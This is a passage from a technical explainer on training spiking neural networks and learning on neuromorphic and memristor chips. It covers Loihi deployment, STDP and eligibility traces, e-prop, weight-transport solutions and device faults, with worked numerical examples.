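Developers can also avoid the problem by training an ordinary network first and converting it, so that each neuron's output becomes a spike rate. *Roadmap to Neuromorphic Computing with Emerging Technologies* (2024) describes this as the approach used before surrogate gradients let researchers train spiking networks from scratch. Converted networks tend to need long runs, because a neuron that can spike only once per step needs 100 steps to express 0.37 exactly. A third option uses the exact time of each spike, which shifts smoothly when a weight changes. By the time of *Training Spiking Neural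 Networks Using Lessons From Deep Learning* (2021), this option had become less prominent than surrogate gradients, partly because a neuron that never spikes has no spike time to adjust.

### From the GPU to the neuromorphic chip

*A Complete Pipeline for deploying SNNs with Synaptic Delays on Loihi 2* (Meszaros, Knight and colleagues, 2025) shows how a trained network typically gets onto a chip. The team, from the University of Sussex and Intel Labs, wanted Loihi 2 to recognise spoken words. They trained the networks on GPUs with an exact method that stores neuron states only when spikes occur. Training adjusted both the weight and the delay of each connection. They then rounded the weights from 32 bits to 8, exported the network to a file and loaded it onto the chip, which used it only for inference.

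The best network for a set of 35 spoken commands kept most of its accuracy on Loihi 2. It scored 71.4% on the GPU, averaged over five training runs, and the one version tested on the chip scored 69.8%. Loihi 2 supports delays of at most 62 time steps, which limited the delays the network could use in training. Earlier networks without that limit had scored about 5% better.

On a smaller set of spoken digits, processed one recording at a time, Loihi 2 was up to 18 times faster than a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer for embedded devices, and used up to 250 times less energy. When the Jetson processed 128 recordings together, using networks without delays, Loihi 2's energy advantage shrank to about 20 times. All of these figures are for inference and exclude the energy used in training.

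Much of the deep-learning work on the first Loihi used the same approach, which Pagkalos and Poirazi describe as typical of spiking networks. *Intelligence Processing Units Accelerate Neuromorphic Learning* (2022) lists it as one of the two most common uses of neuromorphic hardware, alongside online learning with simple local rules.

The learning circuits on Loihi and Loihi 2 are built for local rules. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A highly energy-efficient multi-core neuromorphic architecture for training deep spiking neural networks*, argue that such rules can optimise only shallow networks. A developer who wants a deep network on one of these chips therefore has a strong reason to train it elsewhere.

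*Surrogate gradients for analog neuromorphic computing* (2020) describes an arrangement in between, in which the BrainScaleS-2 chip was part of the training loop and the updates were based on what its analogue circuits actually did. Training then corrected for small manufacturing differences between those circuits, without a separate calibration. It also fitted the weights to that particular chip, so they might work less well on another.

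### Why developers freeze the result

If a company sells 10,000 door devices that all run the same frozen weights, it can test one version on recordings kept out of the training data, and the result applies to every device with the same hardware and software. If each device kept learning, the company would soon have 10,000 different networks, none of which it had tested.

Freezing the weights also lets developers compare versions reliably. Suppose version 2 identifies 96% of the test sounds and version 1 only 94%, but version 2 gets far more muffled knocks wrong. The developers can discover this before customers do, because neither version changes between tests and use. If testing misses a fault, the company can reinstall version 1. Undoing a fault is harder in a device that has kept learning. The company would need a saved copy of the earlier weights, and restoring it would also erase anything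 useful the device had learned since.

Google Cloud's *MLOps*, a guide to running machine-learning systems, describes the usual cycle. Developers train a model on part of their data and test it on another part that it has not seen. They compare it with the model already in use and check that it works consistently for different groups, such as customers in different regions. If the new model passes, they release it to a small share of users, or run it alongside the old one in a controlled comparison, before it takes over all the traffic. They keep a record of the previous model in case they need to go back to it.

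A frozen model can still get worse because its weights stay the same while the world changes. For example, a shop's recommendations can fall behind fashion. Google Cloud therefore advises companies to monitor models in use and retrain them regularly. Companies can retrain on a schedule, or when new data arrive, accuracy drops or the inputs start to look different. Those with the simplest setup release a new version only a couple of times a year. More advanced companies automate the whole process and may release far more often.

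Such a system does learn from experience, and if releases are frequent, its users might not notice that it doesn't learn continuously. But each new set of weights has to pass a test before anyone relies on it. A device that updates itself after every sample uses its new weights immediately, unless its designers add a similar check.

### Gradient training can also run during use

Gradient descent can also work online, updating the weights as new examples arrive. The two-weight network learned from a single example, but it could have received a new one before each update. In 1960, Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff at Stanford built ADALINE, a single-layer network in hardware that used a form of gradient descent to adjust its weights and reduce the error against a teacher's signal.

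Deep networks can also be trained on the device that uses them, even a very small one. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *On-Device Training Under 256KB Memory*, trained an image network on a microcontroller, one picture at a time. They reduced the memory needed from 303 megabytes in PyTorch to 141 kilobytes. They updated only the weights that contributed most to accuracy, and applied each update immediately so that they didn't have to store its gradient. They also rescaled the gradients to make training work with 8-bit numbers. On a standard test for small devices, the network performed as well as one trained in the cloud. But it had already learned general visual features from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so the microcontroller was adapting a trained network.

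For spiking networks, Neftci and colleagues describe a way to compute gradients forward in time. The network keeps a running record of how each weight has affected each neuron, so it can update its weights at any moment without storing its history. The full method needs memory that grows with the cube of the number of neurons in a layer, so a layer of 1,000 neurons needs around a billion values, however short the recording. Approximations reduce this to a million or even a thousand values, and some of them give learning rules local enough for a chip to use.

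*Gradient-Free Training of Spiking Neural Networks via Low-Rank Evolution Strategies* (2026) overstates the problem when it calls surrogate-gradient training unsuitable for neuromorphic hardware. *The backpropagation algorithm implemented on spiking neuromorphic hardware* reports exact backpropagation running entirely on a chip. The network had only three layers and classified small images of digits and clothing about as accurately as spiking networks trained off the chip.

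Li and colleagues have designed a processor for deeper networks. Each core has separate circuits for the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight gradients, and all three work at the same time on different examples. So far they have tested the design in simulation and on reprogrammable chips, but not on a custom chip. The processor still learns in batches and changes its weights only when a batch is finished.

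## How can a chip change its own weights while it runs?

A chip can update a weight during use if it can compute the change from values stored close to that weight. The simplest rules use only the spike times of the two neurons a connection joins. These rules pick up regularities in the input, but to learn a task, the chip also needs a signal such as a reward or an error. Getting the right signal to every connection is fairly easy in a one-layer network and much harder in a deep one.

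### Spike-timing-dependent plasticity

In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that a connection between two neurons grows stronger when one repeatedly helps make the other fire. Engineers call such rules Hebbian. BindsNET's *Part II*, a guide to software for simulating spiking networks, gives the popular summary: "Cells that fire together wire together."

Spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP) also takes account of the order of the spikes. If the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving neuron, it may have helped to cause the second spike, and the connection becomes stronger. If it fires shortly afterwards, it can't have helped, and the connection becomes weaker. With Δt as the receiving neuron's spike time minus the sending neuron's, the usual formula is

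Δw = A₊ · exp(−Δt/τ) if Δt > 0

Δw = −A₋ · exp(Δt/τ) if Δt < 0

A₊ and A₋ set the largest possible increase and decrease, and τ sets how quickly the effect fades as the spikes get further apart.

Suppose A₊ is 0.01, A₋ is 0.012 and τ is 20 milliseconds. If the sending neuron fires 10 milliseconds before the receiving one, the weight changes by 0.01 × exp(−0.5) = 0.01 × 0.607, or about +0.0061. If it fires 10 milliseconds afterward, the change is −0.012 × 0.607, or about −0.0073. For spikes 60 milliseconds apart, the changes shrink to +0.0005 and −0.0006.

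Designers often make the decrease slightly larger than the increase, as here. When two neurons fire at unrelated times, both orders are equally likely, so the average change is a small decrease and the connection between them gradually weakens.

### Traces

To apply the formula literally, a chip would have to store every recent spike time and compare each new spike with all of them. Chips avoid this by using traces. A trace is a number that jumps by a fixed amount when a neuron spikes and then decays towards zero. With a time constant of 20 milliseconds, the trace keeps about 95.1% of its value each millisecond, so after 10 milliseconds a trace of 1 falls to exp(−0.5), or about 0.607, the same value the formula gives.

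The chip needs one trace for the sending neuron (x) and one for the receiving neuron (y). Each trace jumps by 1 when its neuron spikes. When the receiving neuron spikes, the chip reads x and adds 0.01 · x to the weight. When the sending neuron spikes, the chip reads y and subtracts 0.012 · y from the weight.

| Time (ms) | Which neuron spikes | x | y | Change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sending | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
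| 10 | Receiving | 0.607 | 1.000 | +0.0061 |
| 25 | Sending | 1.287 | 0.472 | −0.0057 |
| 30 | Receiving | 1.002 | 1.368 | +0.0100 |

The last change depends on both of the sending neuron's earlier spikes, although the chip stored only one number for them. All of a neuron's outgoing connections can use the same trace, so a neuron with a thousand of them doesn't need a thousand copies.

### What STDP leaves out

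The STDP formula contains the times of two spikes and three constants, but no term for the correct answer. Suppose the door device from the first section runs on spikes, and the household's dog usually barks just before the "knock" neuron fires. STDP will strengthen the connection from the input that responds to barking, and after a while barking alone may be enough to make the device report a knock. Barking does correlate with knocks, but the owner wanted the device to detect the knocks themselves. Providing a "no knock" label would not help, because the formula does not use labels.

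The rule can also create a feedback loop. A stronger connection makes the receiving neuron more likely to fire just after the sending one, which strengthens the connection again. Designers therefore cap the weights or add other controls. Saponati, De Luca and colleagues (2026) note in *A feedback control optimizer for online and hardware-aware training* that rules without a teaching signal often need extensive tuning and several built-in stabilising mechanisms to work well on neuromorphic hardware.

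### Three-factor rules and eligibility traces

A three-factor rule keeps a term like the one STDP calculates but multiplies it by another signal:

Δw = η · M · e

Here, η is the learning rate, e depends on the first two factors (the activity of the two neurons), and M is the third factor. M can be a single number for the whole network, such as a reward, or a separate number for each neuron, such as that neuron's error. When M is zero, the weight stays the same. A negative M reverses the direction of the change. If the door device received an M of −1 after every false alarm, the connection from the barking input would weaken.

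Rewards usually come late. The owner might press a "wrong" button half a second after the alarm, when the traces from the table have decayed almost to nothing. An eligibility trace lasts long enough to link the earlier spikes to the reward. Anulum's *dopamine stdp*, another software guide, describes a version that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich proposed. When two spikes occur close together, the STDP value goes into the eligibility trace, which decays over about a second, instead of changing the connection's weight immediately. When the reward arrives, the chip multiplies it by what remains of the trace to get the weight change.

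With the earlier numbers, a pair of spikes 10 milliseconds apart adds 0.0061 to the trace. If a reward of 1 arrives half a second later and η is 1, the weight increases by 0.0061 × exp(−0.5), or about 0.0037. If the reward arrives after three seconds, the increase is only 0.0003. A longer-lasting trace would work with later rewards, but it would also give credit to more connections that happened to be active in the meantime.

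### E-prop

Eligibility traces can also approximate backpropagation through time. The best-known way to do this is e-prop, short for eligibility propagation. Researchers at Graz University of Technology, including Guillaume Bellec and Wolfgang Maass, published it in 2020. They started from the fact that the gradient for a weight can take this form:

gradient = Σₜ L(t) · e(t)

Here e(t) measures how the weight has affected the receiving neuron's own state up to step t. The chip can calculate e(t) as it runs, using a trace. The learning signal L(t) measures how the loss would change if that neuron became slightly more active at step t.

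We can calculate e(t) for the single-input neuron from the first section. Its leak factor was 0.8 and its input spiked at steps 1 and 3, so the trace of the input at step 3 is 0.64 + 1 = 1.64. At the stored value of 0.82, the substitute slope was about 0.13. Multiplying the trace by the slope gives e = 0.21. Suppose L is −0.5, which means more activity would reduce the loss. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight increases by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.21, or about 0.01. This update requires no record of the earlier steps and no backward pass.

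So far, the substitute slope is the only approximation in the formula. But the exact value of L(t) depends on the future, because a spike at step 3 can make other neurons fire at step 4, and these can change the output at step 10. E-prop leaves out all such indirect effects and uses only the error already visible at the network's output, weighted by how strongly the neuron is supposed to influence that output.

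This can reverse the direction of an update. Suppose that one more spike from a neuron would immediately lower the loss by 0.5, but would also excite a second neuron that raises the loss by 0.8 a few steps later. The spike's total effect is to raise the loss by 0.3, so the weight should decrease. E-prop counts only the immediate effect of −0.5, so it increases the weight. The method works best when a neuron's immediate effect on the output is a good guide to its total effect. It can still learn from events far apart in time if the neuron itself has a slowly changing internal state, because the eligibility trace follows that state.

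E-prop needs to store at most a few traces per connection, no matter how long the recording is. In a large network, this takes far less memory than computing exact gradients forward in time.

### Loihi's learning engine

*Loihi* calls programmable learning rules the most important of the Intel chip's new features. The engine that runs these rules can change three variables at each connection: the weight (1 to 9 bits), the delay (up to 6 bits), and a general-purpose "tag" (up to 8 bits) that can hold a value such as an eligibility trace.

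The programmer can write a sum-of-products rule for any of these variables. Intel's *Custom Learning Rules*, a tutorial for Lava, the company's software for programming these chips, lists what the products may contain:

- whether the sending or receiving neuron has just spiked
- two traces of the sending neuron and three of the receiving neuron
- the connection's own weight, delay and tag, or just their signs
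- constants that the programmer picks

The list doesn't include the weights of other connections. In the two-weight network from the previous section, the correct update for the first weight depended on the second weight, so a Loihi rule can't express it directly. Another part of the network would have to calculate the missing information and send it to the receiving neuron, for instance through a trace.

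Intel's example in the tutorial is STDP:

dw = −2 · x₀ · y₁ + 2 · y₀ · x₁

x₀ is 1 if the sending neuron has just spiked and 0 otherwise, and y₀ is the same for the receiving neuron. x₁ and y₁ are their traces. In the example each trace jumps by 16 at a spike and decays with a time constant of 10 steps. If the receiving neuron fires 10 steps after the sending one, the weight increases by 2 × 16 × exp(−1), or about 12. It started at 50, so this is a large change, suitable for a demonstration but probably not for a product. Every one of these constants comes from the user. Swapping the plus and minus signs would turn the same chip into one that weakens the connections STDP strengthens.

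Loihi records spikes over a short period, called a learning epoch, and calculates the weight changes at the end rather than at each spike. The tutorial uses epochs of two steps. According to Intel, the delay makes no difference in theory as long as each connection has at most one spike per epoch. A user with very active neurons therefore has to keep the epochs short.

Loihi rounds weight updates randomly so that small ones don't always become zero. A change of 0.3 units, for example, becomes a full unit 30% of the time and zero otherwise, so the updates are correct on average even though each one is wrong. *Online Few-shot Gesture Learning on a Neuromorphic Processor* describes this rounding for weights and for the chip's 7-bit traces.

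The learning engine has no built-in error signal, so supervised learning needs a workaround. *Emulating Brain-like Rapid Learning in Neuromorphic Edge Computing* (2024) describes one used on the first Loihi. The chip contains small conventional processors beside its neuron cores. A program on these processors compares the network's output with the label and writes the error into one of the receiving neuron's traces. The learning engine then multiplies that value by a trace of the sending neuron and by the learning rate. Traces can't hold negative errors, so the researchers added a constant to every error. If there is no label or the error is below a threshold, the program writes zero and the weights don't change.

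Loihi 2 makes this easier because a neuron can write its own traces directly. The network in *Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2* supplies its third factor this way. Intel also provides a ready-made rule for STDP with rewards.

### Control neurons as the source of the error

Saponati and colleagues found a way to produce the error with spiking neurons, so that no conventional processor has to calculate it. They pair each output neuron with two extra neurons, one positive and one negative. Both receive the output neuron's spikes along with a stream of target spikes that represents the desired firing rate. If the output neuron fires too slowly, the positive control neuron becomes active and excites it. If the output neuron fires too fast, the negative one becomes active and inhibits it. The resulting feedback current also determines the weight change:

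new weight = old weight + η × feedback current × input spike

Suppose the target is 100 spikes per second and the output neuron fires at only 60. The positive control neuron fires, and each input spike that arrives during this time strengthens its connection. As the weights increase, the output neuron needs less feedback to reach the target. Once it reaches 100 spikes per second by itself, the feedback and the weight changes both average out to zero. After training, the control neurons switch off.

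The update uses only the input spike and a current the receiving neuron already gets, so the rule is local. It runs in a single phase, with no stored history or backward pass. But the network needs a target for every training example, so someone must label the data first.

The team tested the method in simulation on two small tasks. In the first, the network identified the faster of two inputs, which fired at 50 and 100 spikes per second, with 100% accuracy. The second, called Yin-Yang, involves assigning points inside a yin-yang symbol to the yin region, the yang region or one of the dots. The spiking network classified 63% of the points correctly, compared with 66% for an ordinary single-layer network trained with backpropagation.

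Both networks had only one layer, so their near parity shows that the new rule can get about as much out of one layer as backpropagation can. It doesn't show whether the rule could train a second layer. Yin-Yang needs more than one because its regions have curved borders, which a single layer can only approximate crudely. *Event-Based Backpropagation can compute Exact Gradients for Spiking Neural Networks* (2020) gives about 64% as the typical score of a shallow classifier and says that high accuracy requires a hidden layer, meaning a layer between input and output.

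Saponati and colleagues also simulated continuous learning, in which examples arrive one after another and the network never resets. The network solved the easy task within 500 examples. On Yin-Yang it matched its earlier accuracy after either 50,000 or 10,000 examples; the paper gives both figures. The team then added random deviations to each neuron's parameters to imitate analogue hardware. Accuracy held steady with deviations of up to about 10% and dropped beyond that. Replacing each neuron with two restored accuracy, even with deviations of 20%, which are typical of analogue circuits.

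In *Mixed-signal implementation of feedback-control optimizer for single-layer Spiking Neural Networks*, Haag, Metzner and colleagues (2026) moved the method to a real chip, the DYNAP-SE. The chip has four cores with a total of 1,024 analogue neurons, and each neuron has up to 64 input connections. The neurons vary so much that the team used ten for every neuron in the design. The connections are also too noisy to set to precise strengths, so the team represented a stronger weight by adding more parallel connections.

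The chip scored 100% on the easy task and 67% on Yin-Yang, slightly better than the simulation. Haag and colleagues estimate its power draw during inference at 41 and 189 microwatts. The chip did not compute the weight updates, although they describe the result as on-chip training. It ran the neurons, including the control neurons, for a fixed period and sent the recorded spikes over a USB cable to an ordinary computer, which estimated the feedback current, calculated the new weights, rounded them and rewired the chip. The power figures leave out this computer. Before training, the team also had to calibrate the inputs, connections and control neurons. In his summary of the work in *Mixed-signal implementation of feedback-control optimizer for single-layer spiking neural networks*, Saponati acknowledges that it is "not yet a fully embedded learning circuit."

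An embedded version looks feasible because the rule is simple and the control neurons already run on the chip. Adding layers would be harder. Haag and colleagues point out that the feedback would then have to reach the hidden layers through connections with their own weights, and that the network would need another rule to learn those weights.

### Spike-based alignment learning

Backpropagation sends errors backward through a network, multiplying them by the same weights that the forward signals passed through. This is easy on an ordinary computer because the program can read any weight from memory. On a chip whose physical connections carry spikes in only one direction, the error needs a separate return connection, and nothing guarantees that its weight matches the forward one. Researchers call this the weight transport problem.

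In the two-weight example, sending the error back through a weight of −0.4 instead of 0.4 would have moved the first weight in the wrong direction.

*Spike-based alignment learning solves the weight transport problem* (Gierlich, Baumbach and colleagues, 2026) proposes a local rule, called SAL, that makes the weights of the forward and backward connections between two neurons match. When two neurons, A and B, are connected in both directions, each also fires at random times because of noise. If the connection from A to B is stronger, B tends to fire sooner after A than A does after B. Both connections have access to the spikes of both neurons, so each can adjust its weight in response to this difference in timing, without any information about the other's weight.

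The adjustment is STDP with the signs reversed. A connection weakens when its receiving neuron fires just after its sending neuron, and strengthens when they fire in the opposite order. The stronger connection produces more of the close pairs that weaken it, so the two weights converge. If they start at 0.8 and 0.4, both end up near 0.6. If only the weaker connection follows the rule, it climbs to 0.8. A designer who wants backpropagation would choose this second arrangement. The forward weights learn the task with some other rule, and SAL keeps the return weights in line with them so that they can carry an error signal generated elsewhere.

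The rule depends on noise because, if neurons fired only in response to their inputs, a weak connection might never detectably affect the spike times. Gierlich and colleagues suggest enough noise to make each neuron fire at about half its maximum rate even without input, but report that less often works. Analogue chips are already noisy, and digital ones can generate noise.

All the tests were simulations. When the return weight in a chain of two neurons started with the wrong sign, the forward weight moved in the wrong direction for the first five passes through the data. SAL then flipped the return weight's sign, and the network learned the correct values. With fixed random return weights, runs that started with the wrong sign did not recover.

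The largest test used a five-layer image network on three standard sets of small pictures. SAL played a smaller part in it than a reader might expect from the abstract. Ordinary gradient descent trained the forward weights of a non-spiking network. Before each pass through the data, the researchers copied the weights of its last three layers into a separate spiking network, let SAL adjust the return weights there, and copied the return weights back. The first two layers did not use SAL. On all three sets, full backpropagation was the most accurate and fixed random return weights were the least accurate. SAL was in between, and slightly more accurate than two other methods for matching the weights.

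SAL also takes time, because the adjustment needed 320 seconds of simulated time before each pass. Gierlich and colleagues estimate that a brain-like system would take about 5,000 seconds to process the 50,000 pictures, so the adjustment would add about 6% to that time. For a much faster chip, the percentage would depend on how much its neurons speed up compared with everything else.

*Novel learning mechanism for brain-inspired networks*, a September 2026 press release from the University of Bern, acknowledges that backpropagation remains more accurate. It quotes the group's leader, Mihai Petrovici: "Our goal is not to replace backpropagation on conventional computers."

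### The credit-assignment problem

When a network makes a mistake, some of its weights contributed a lot, some a little, and some pushed towards the right answer. Working out how each weight affected the result is called the credit-assignment problem. It is simple at the last layer, because each neuron there has a target. Neurons in earlier layers have no target, and their effect on the result depends on every connection between them and the output. A local rule can't use the weights of those connections unless something supplies that information.

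A reward for the whole network is easy to deliver but contains very little information. Suppose two hidden neurons are active when the network gets an answer right. One favours the right answer, and the other favours a wrong one but is too weak to change the result. A reward of +1 strengthens the inputs of both. The mistake shows up only over many trials in which one neuron is active without the other. With a thousand hidden neurons, each accounts for a tiny part of the variation in reward, so learning becomes extremely slow.

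A separate error for each hidden neuron is far more useful, but it has to arrive through return connections. *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* reported in 2016 that the weights on these connections don't have to match the forward weights at the start. Even when the return weights are random and never change, the forward weights tend to move into rough agreement with them, so the errors become more useful over time. But the method works less well in deep networks. Akrout, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Learning without Weight Transport*, found that random return weights performed poorly on the photographs in ImageNet.

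Akrout and colleagues also tested two ways of learning the return weights, and both came close to backpropagation on ImageNet. This is probably the best evidence that the weight transport problem need not prevent deep learning, but their networks did not use spikes and were run on ordinary computers. One method gives the forward and return connections identical updates while all weights slowly decay, so any initial difference disappears. Two analogue circuits would not make identical updates. When Gierlich and colleagues added that kind of variation to a simulated network of seven spiking neurons, the decay method made learning worse at every noise level, while SAL improved it.

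*Spike-based causal inference for weight alignment* (Guerguiev, Kording and Richards, 2019) had already shown that neurons in spiking networks could learn suitable return weights by comparing what happens when they barely reach their threshold with what happens when they barely miss it. The learned weights beat random ones on several image tasks. This method takes about 90 seconds of simulated time, compared with 320 for SAL, but it needs separate phases in which only some of the neurons are stimulated, and each connection has to store and fit several extra values. Current learning engines don't support this, but many neuromorphic chips already support STDP, and SAL needs little more than a change of sign.

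Digital chips avoid the variation between analogue circuits but have other limits. *In-Hardware Learning of Multilayer Spiking Neural Networks on a Neuromorphic Processor* attributed the lack of methods for training several layers on Loihi to low precision, restricted connections between cores and the narrow form that learning rules can take. The network used to demonstrate exact backpropagation on Loihi had three layers. Gierlich and colleagues say that work is under way to implement mechanisms like theirs in hardware, but in their own five-layer test, a conventional computer still calculated the errors and passed them back.

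## What changes when a weight is the physical state of a device?

A chip that stores a weight as the conductance of a memristor can't set that weight exactly. Each voltage pulse changes the conductance by a slightly unpredictable amount, and two devices that receive the same pulses end up with different values. Learning on the chip can compensate for much of this variation, but the resulting weights suit that chip and may work less well on another.

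### How a memristor array multiplies

A memristor array is a grid of wires with a memristor at each crossing. Inputs arrive as voltages on the rows, and outputs leave as currents on the columns. Each device multiplies its voltage by its conductance (Ohm's law), and the currents in each column add up (Kirchhoff's current law). At 1 volt, a device with a conductance of 1 microsiemens (µS) carries a current of 1 microampere (µA).

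| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1, at 0.2 V | 50 µS, so 10 µA | 20 µS, so 4 µA |
| Row 2, at 0.1 V | 10 µS, so 1 µA | 40 µS, so 4 µA |
| Total current | 11 µA | 8 µA |

The four multiplications and two additions happen at once, and a bigger array works the same way. To pass the results to digital circuits, the chip has to convert each current into a number. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026) warns that this conversion can use more energy than the calculation itself.

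A conductance can't be negative, so designers usually give each weight two devices and subtract the second conductance from the first. A pair at 30 and 50 µS, for example, represents a weight of −20.

The same array also works in reverse. With 0.2 V on column 1 and 0.1 V on column 2, row 1 carries 10 + 2 = 12 µA and row 2 carries 2 + 4 = 6 µA. Backpropagation needs this calculation, and the weight transport problem doesn't arise because the errors pass through the same devices as the inputs did. But *Forward-only learning in memristor arrays with month-scale stability* (Renaudineau, Diallo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the reverse pass needs extra circuits.

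### How a pulse changes a weight

In a common type of memristor, a thin conductive filament runs through a layer of hafnium oxide. A "set" pulse builds the filament up and raises the conductance, while a "reset" pulse partly dissolves it. Reading takes a lower voltage, which leaves the filament almost unchanged. One of the chips that Renaudineau and colleagues used reads at 0.2 V and writes with 0.62 V pulses lasting 30 billionths of a second.

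To change a single device, a chip can send half of the write voltage along its row and half along its column. Only the device at the crossing receives the full voltage. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026), a design study, makes the row pulse proportional to the input and the column pulse proportional to the error, so the conductance changes by roughly the product of input and error. For the last layer of a network, this product is the update that gradient descent requires. Instead of splitting the voltage, many chips select each memristor with a transistor beside it.

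Developers normally load a finished network using program-and-verify, in which the chip sends a pulse, reads the device, compares the result with the target, and repeats until the two are close enough. This is too slow and uses too much energy for learning, which may need hundreds of updates per device. Renaudineau and colleagues estimate that a program-and-verify update uses 387 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and a single unchecked pulse uses 0.84. *Modeling Memristor-Based Neural Networks with Manhattan Update* (2025) describes a lower-energy approach, the Manhattan rule, which uses only the sign of the gradient and applies one fixed pulse up or down.

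### Faults that distort learning

Gradient descent assumes that equal steps up and down cancel out, but in many memristors they don't. Suppose an upward pulse adds 2 µS and a downward pulse removes 3 µS. If a weight is already at its best value, the training examples will push it up about as often as down, and each pair of pulses will move it 1 µS below that value. Steps also tend to shrink as a device approaches the end of its range.

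Limited precision makes this worse. *In-memory Training on Analog Devices with Limited Conductance States* (2025) shows mathematically that uneven steps and a small number of distinguishable levels leave an error that more training doesn't remove. Its remedy is to spread each weight over several arrays, with later arrays correcting the errors of earlier ones. A new inference chip from SK hynix, TetraMem and the University of Southern California uses a related method. According to 陳, in *能效是A100十倍！SK海力士發表憶阻器「存算一體」SoC晶片*, the chip's memristors can be set to only about 2 bits of precision, or four levels, and pairing two arrays raises this to the equivalent of 4 bits. Materials researchers have made devices with many more levels. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Synaptic Plasticity Engineering for Neural Precision, Temporal Learning, and Scalable Neuromorphic Systems*, describe one with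 128, but they demonstrated its value in a simulated network.

Noise affects both reading and writing. *Continuous Kinetic Model of Counterion-Mediated Redox Switching in 14-Bit Molecular Memristors* (2026) gives typical variations for one type of memristor: 0.03 to 0.08 µS between readings of the same device, 0.03 µS (about 9%) in the size of a write step, and 0.11 µS between devices. Averaging several readings reduces read noise. Write noise makes individual updates too large or too small, but these errors partly cancel over many updates.

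A device that responds weakly will go on responding weakly, so differences between devices don't cancel out. But training with the chip in the loop can correct for them, as it did on BrainScaleS-2. Spare neurons help too. Renaudineau and colleagues trained a single-layer network on memristors to 69.5% accuracy, compared with 93.3% in software. Their two-layer network reached 90.0%, compared with 93.8% in software, and they attribute the smaller gap to the hidden layer's redundancy. Other designers use the differences. Yi Huang, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, writes in WAMC's *When AI moves to the edge* (2026) that his group's chip uses the natural randomness of its memristors to identify the language of a text, with over 95% accuracy and about 90% less hardware than earlier systems of this kind.

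Conductances also drift when nobody is using the chip, so the weights change without any learning rule updating them. Renaudineau and colleagues set 3,456 devices to values between 16 and 100 µS and left them at room temperature. After 8 days, 94.1% had moved by less than 3 µS, and after 90 days, 90.7% had. They achieved this stability by starting with a thick filament and only dissolving it, in small steps. Devices programmed the usual way, by building the filament up, drifted much more within hours.

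Finally, writing to a device wears it out. The same team applied 1.5 million weak pulses to each of four devices, and all four still responded properly afterward. Training a network took at most about 1,000 pulses per device, so the array could probably learn about 1,500 tasks one after another. A device that received one pulse every second would reach 1.5 million in just over 17 days. Designers therefore skip small updates, which also saves energy.

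### The Tsinghua edge-learning chip

*Edge learning using a fully integrated neuro-inspired memristor chip* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes a chip from Tsinghua University in Beijing that combines memristor arrays with all the conventional circuits needed for learning. Earlier memristor experiments often used an external computer for part of the learning.

The chip holds a network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and 10 outputs. Zhang, Chu and Li (2024) explain in *A Fully-Integrated Memristor Chip for Edge Learning* that the first layer's 78,400 weights come from offline training. The chip's learning circuits update only the last layer's 1,000 weights, about 1.3% of the total. Renaudineau and colleagues note that this design avoids backpropagation.

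The update scheme is called STELLAR, for "sign- and threshold-based learning". After a forward pass, the circuits use the signs of the inputs, outputs and errors to decide whether each weight should go up or down. A threshold filters out small corrections. With a threshold of 0.2, for example, desired changes of 0.3 and 0.9 would each trigger one pulse, and a change of 0.1 would trigger none. The chip applies set pulses in one stage and reset pulses in another, a row at a time, without checking the results. The steps can be inaccurate as long as they usually go in the right direction.

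The team tested the chip on motion control, image classification and speech recognition. In the motion-control task, a small car followed a light. The researchers trained its eight-layer network off the chip on dark scenes, loaded the last two layers onto the chip, and let the chip adjust the final layer for bright scenes. Zhang, Chu and Li report that learning on the chip raised accuracy on the handwritten digits of MNIST from 90.7% to 95.6%, and that combining it with offline training brought accuracy to 96.9%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, accuracy rose from 82.0% to 94.4%. This result almost certainly depends on a larger feature extractor with fixed weights, because a network with only one hidden layer of 100 neurons could hardly score that high on photographs by itself.

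The energy claims are harder to assess because press reports give different figures. Global Times' *China makes breakthrough in system-integrated memristor computing-in-memory chips* reported that learning on the chip takes 3% of the energy of a conventional special-purpose chip, or about 33 times less. Bela, in the South China Morning Post, reported that it was "up to 75 times more efficient". The two figures may refer to different tasks or baselines. Both articles described the chip as a laboratory device.

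### Newer chips and experiments

Renaudineau and colleagues trained two layers, one more than on the Tsinghua chip, with a method based on Geoffrey Hinton's Forward-Forward algorithm. Each layer receives an example with either the correct label or a wrong one. The learning rule adjusts the weights so that the layer's total squared activity is high for correct labels and low for wrong ones. Because each layer has its own target, errors don't have to be passed back through the network. A variant assigns a group of neurons to each category and makes the groups compete, so it needs only one pass per example.

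The task was to tell apart four kinds of bear in photographs. A conventional pre-trained network, running in software, reduced each photograph to 32 numbers, and the memristor layers learned to classify the photographs from those numbers. The two forward-only methods reached 89.5% and 89.6% accuracy, which was not significantly different from the 90.0% that backpropagation achieved on the same devices. One network trained with the single-pass variant kept its accuracy for two months, while one trained with backpropagation lost about three percentage points within a month.

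In these two-layer tests, the memristors stored the weights and received every pulse, but an ordinary computer did the multiplications and calculated the updates. The team's claim that learning would need only 46% more energy than inference is therefore a projection. It compares an estimated 6 microjoules for the pulses with 13 microjoules for the multiplications, and the second figure is based on the measured efficiency of another group's chip.

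*A neuromorphic processor with on-chip learning for beyond-CMOS device integration* (Greatorex, Richter and colleagues, 2025) describes TEXEL, a mixed-signal chip with working learning circuits and contact points for nearly 10,000 pairs of memristors, but no memristors yet. For now, each learning connection holds its weight as a voltage on a capacitor. Spikes push the voltage up or down according to a local rule, and another circuit slowly pulls it to a high or low state, so in the long run each weight stores a single bit.

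In the main test, TEXEL learned two sets of objects, vehicles and colours, from one presentation of each set. Teaching signals trained 40 neurons to respond to vehicles and another 40 to respond to colours. After the researchers switched learning off, each group responded to members of its own set, and neither responded to an unfamiliar object. The inputs were artificial spike patterns, so the test shows that the learning circuits work but gives little evidence of how well they would perform on real sensor data.

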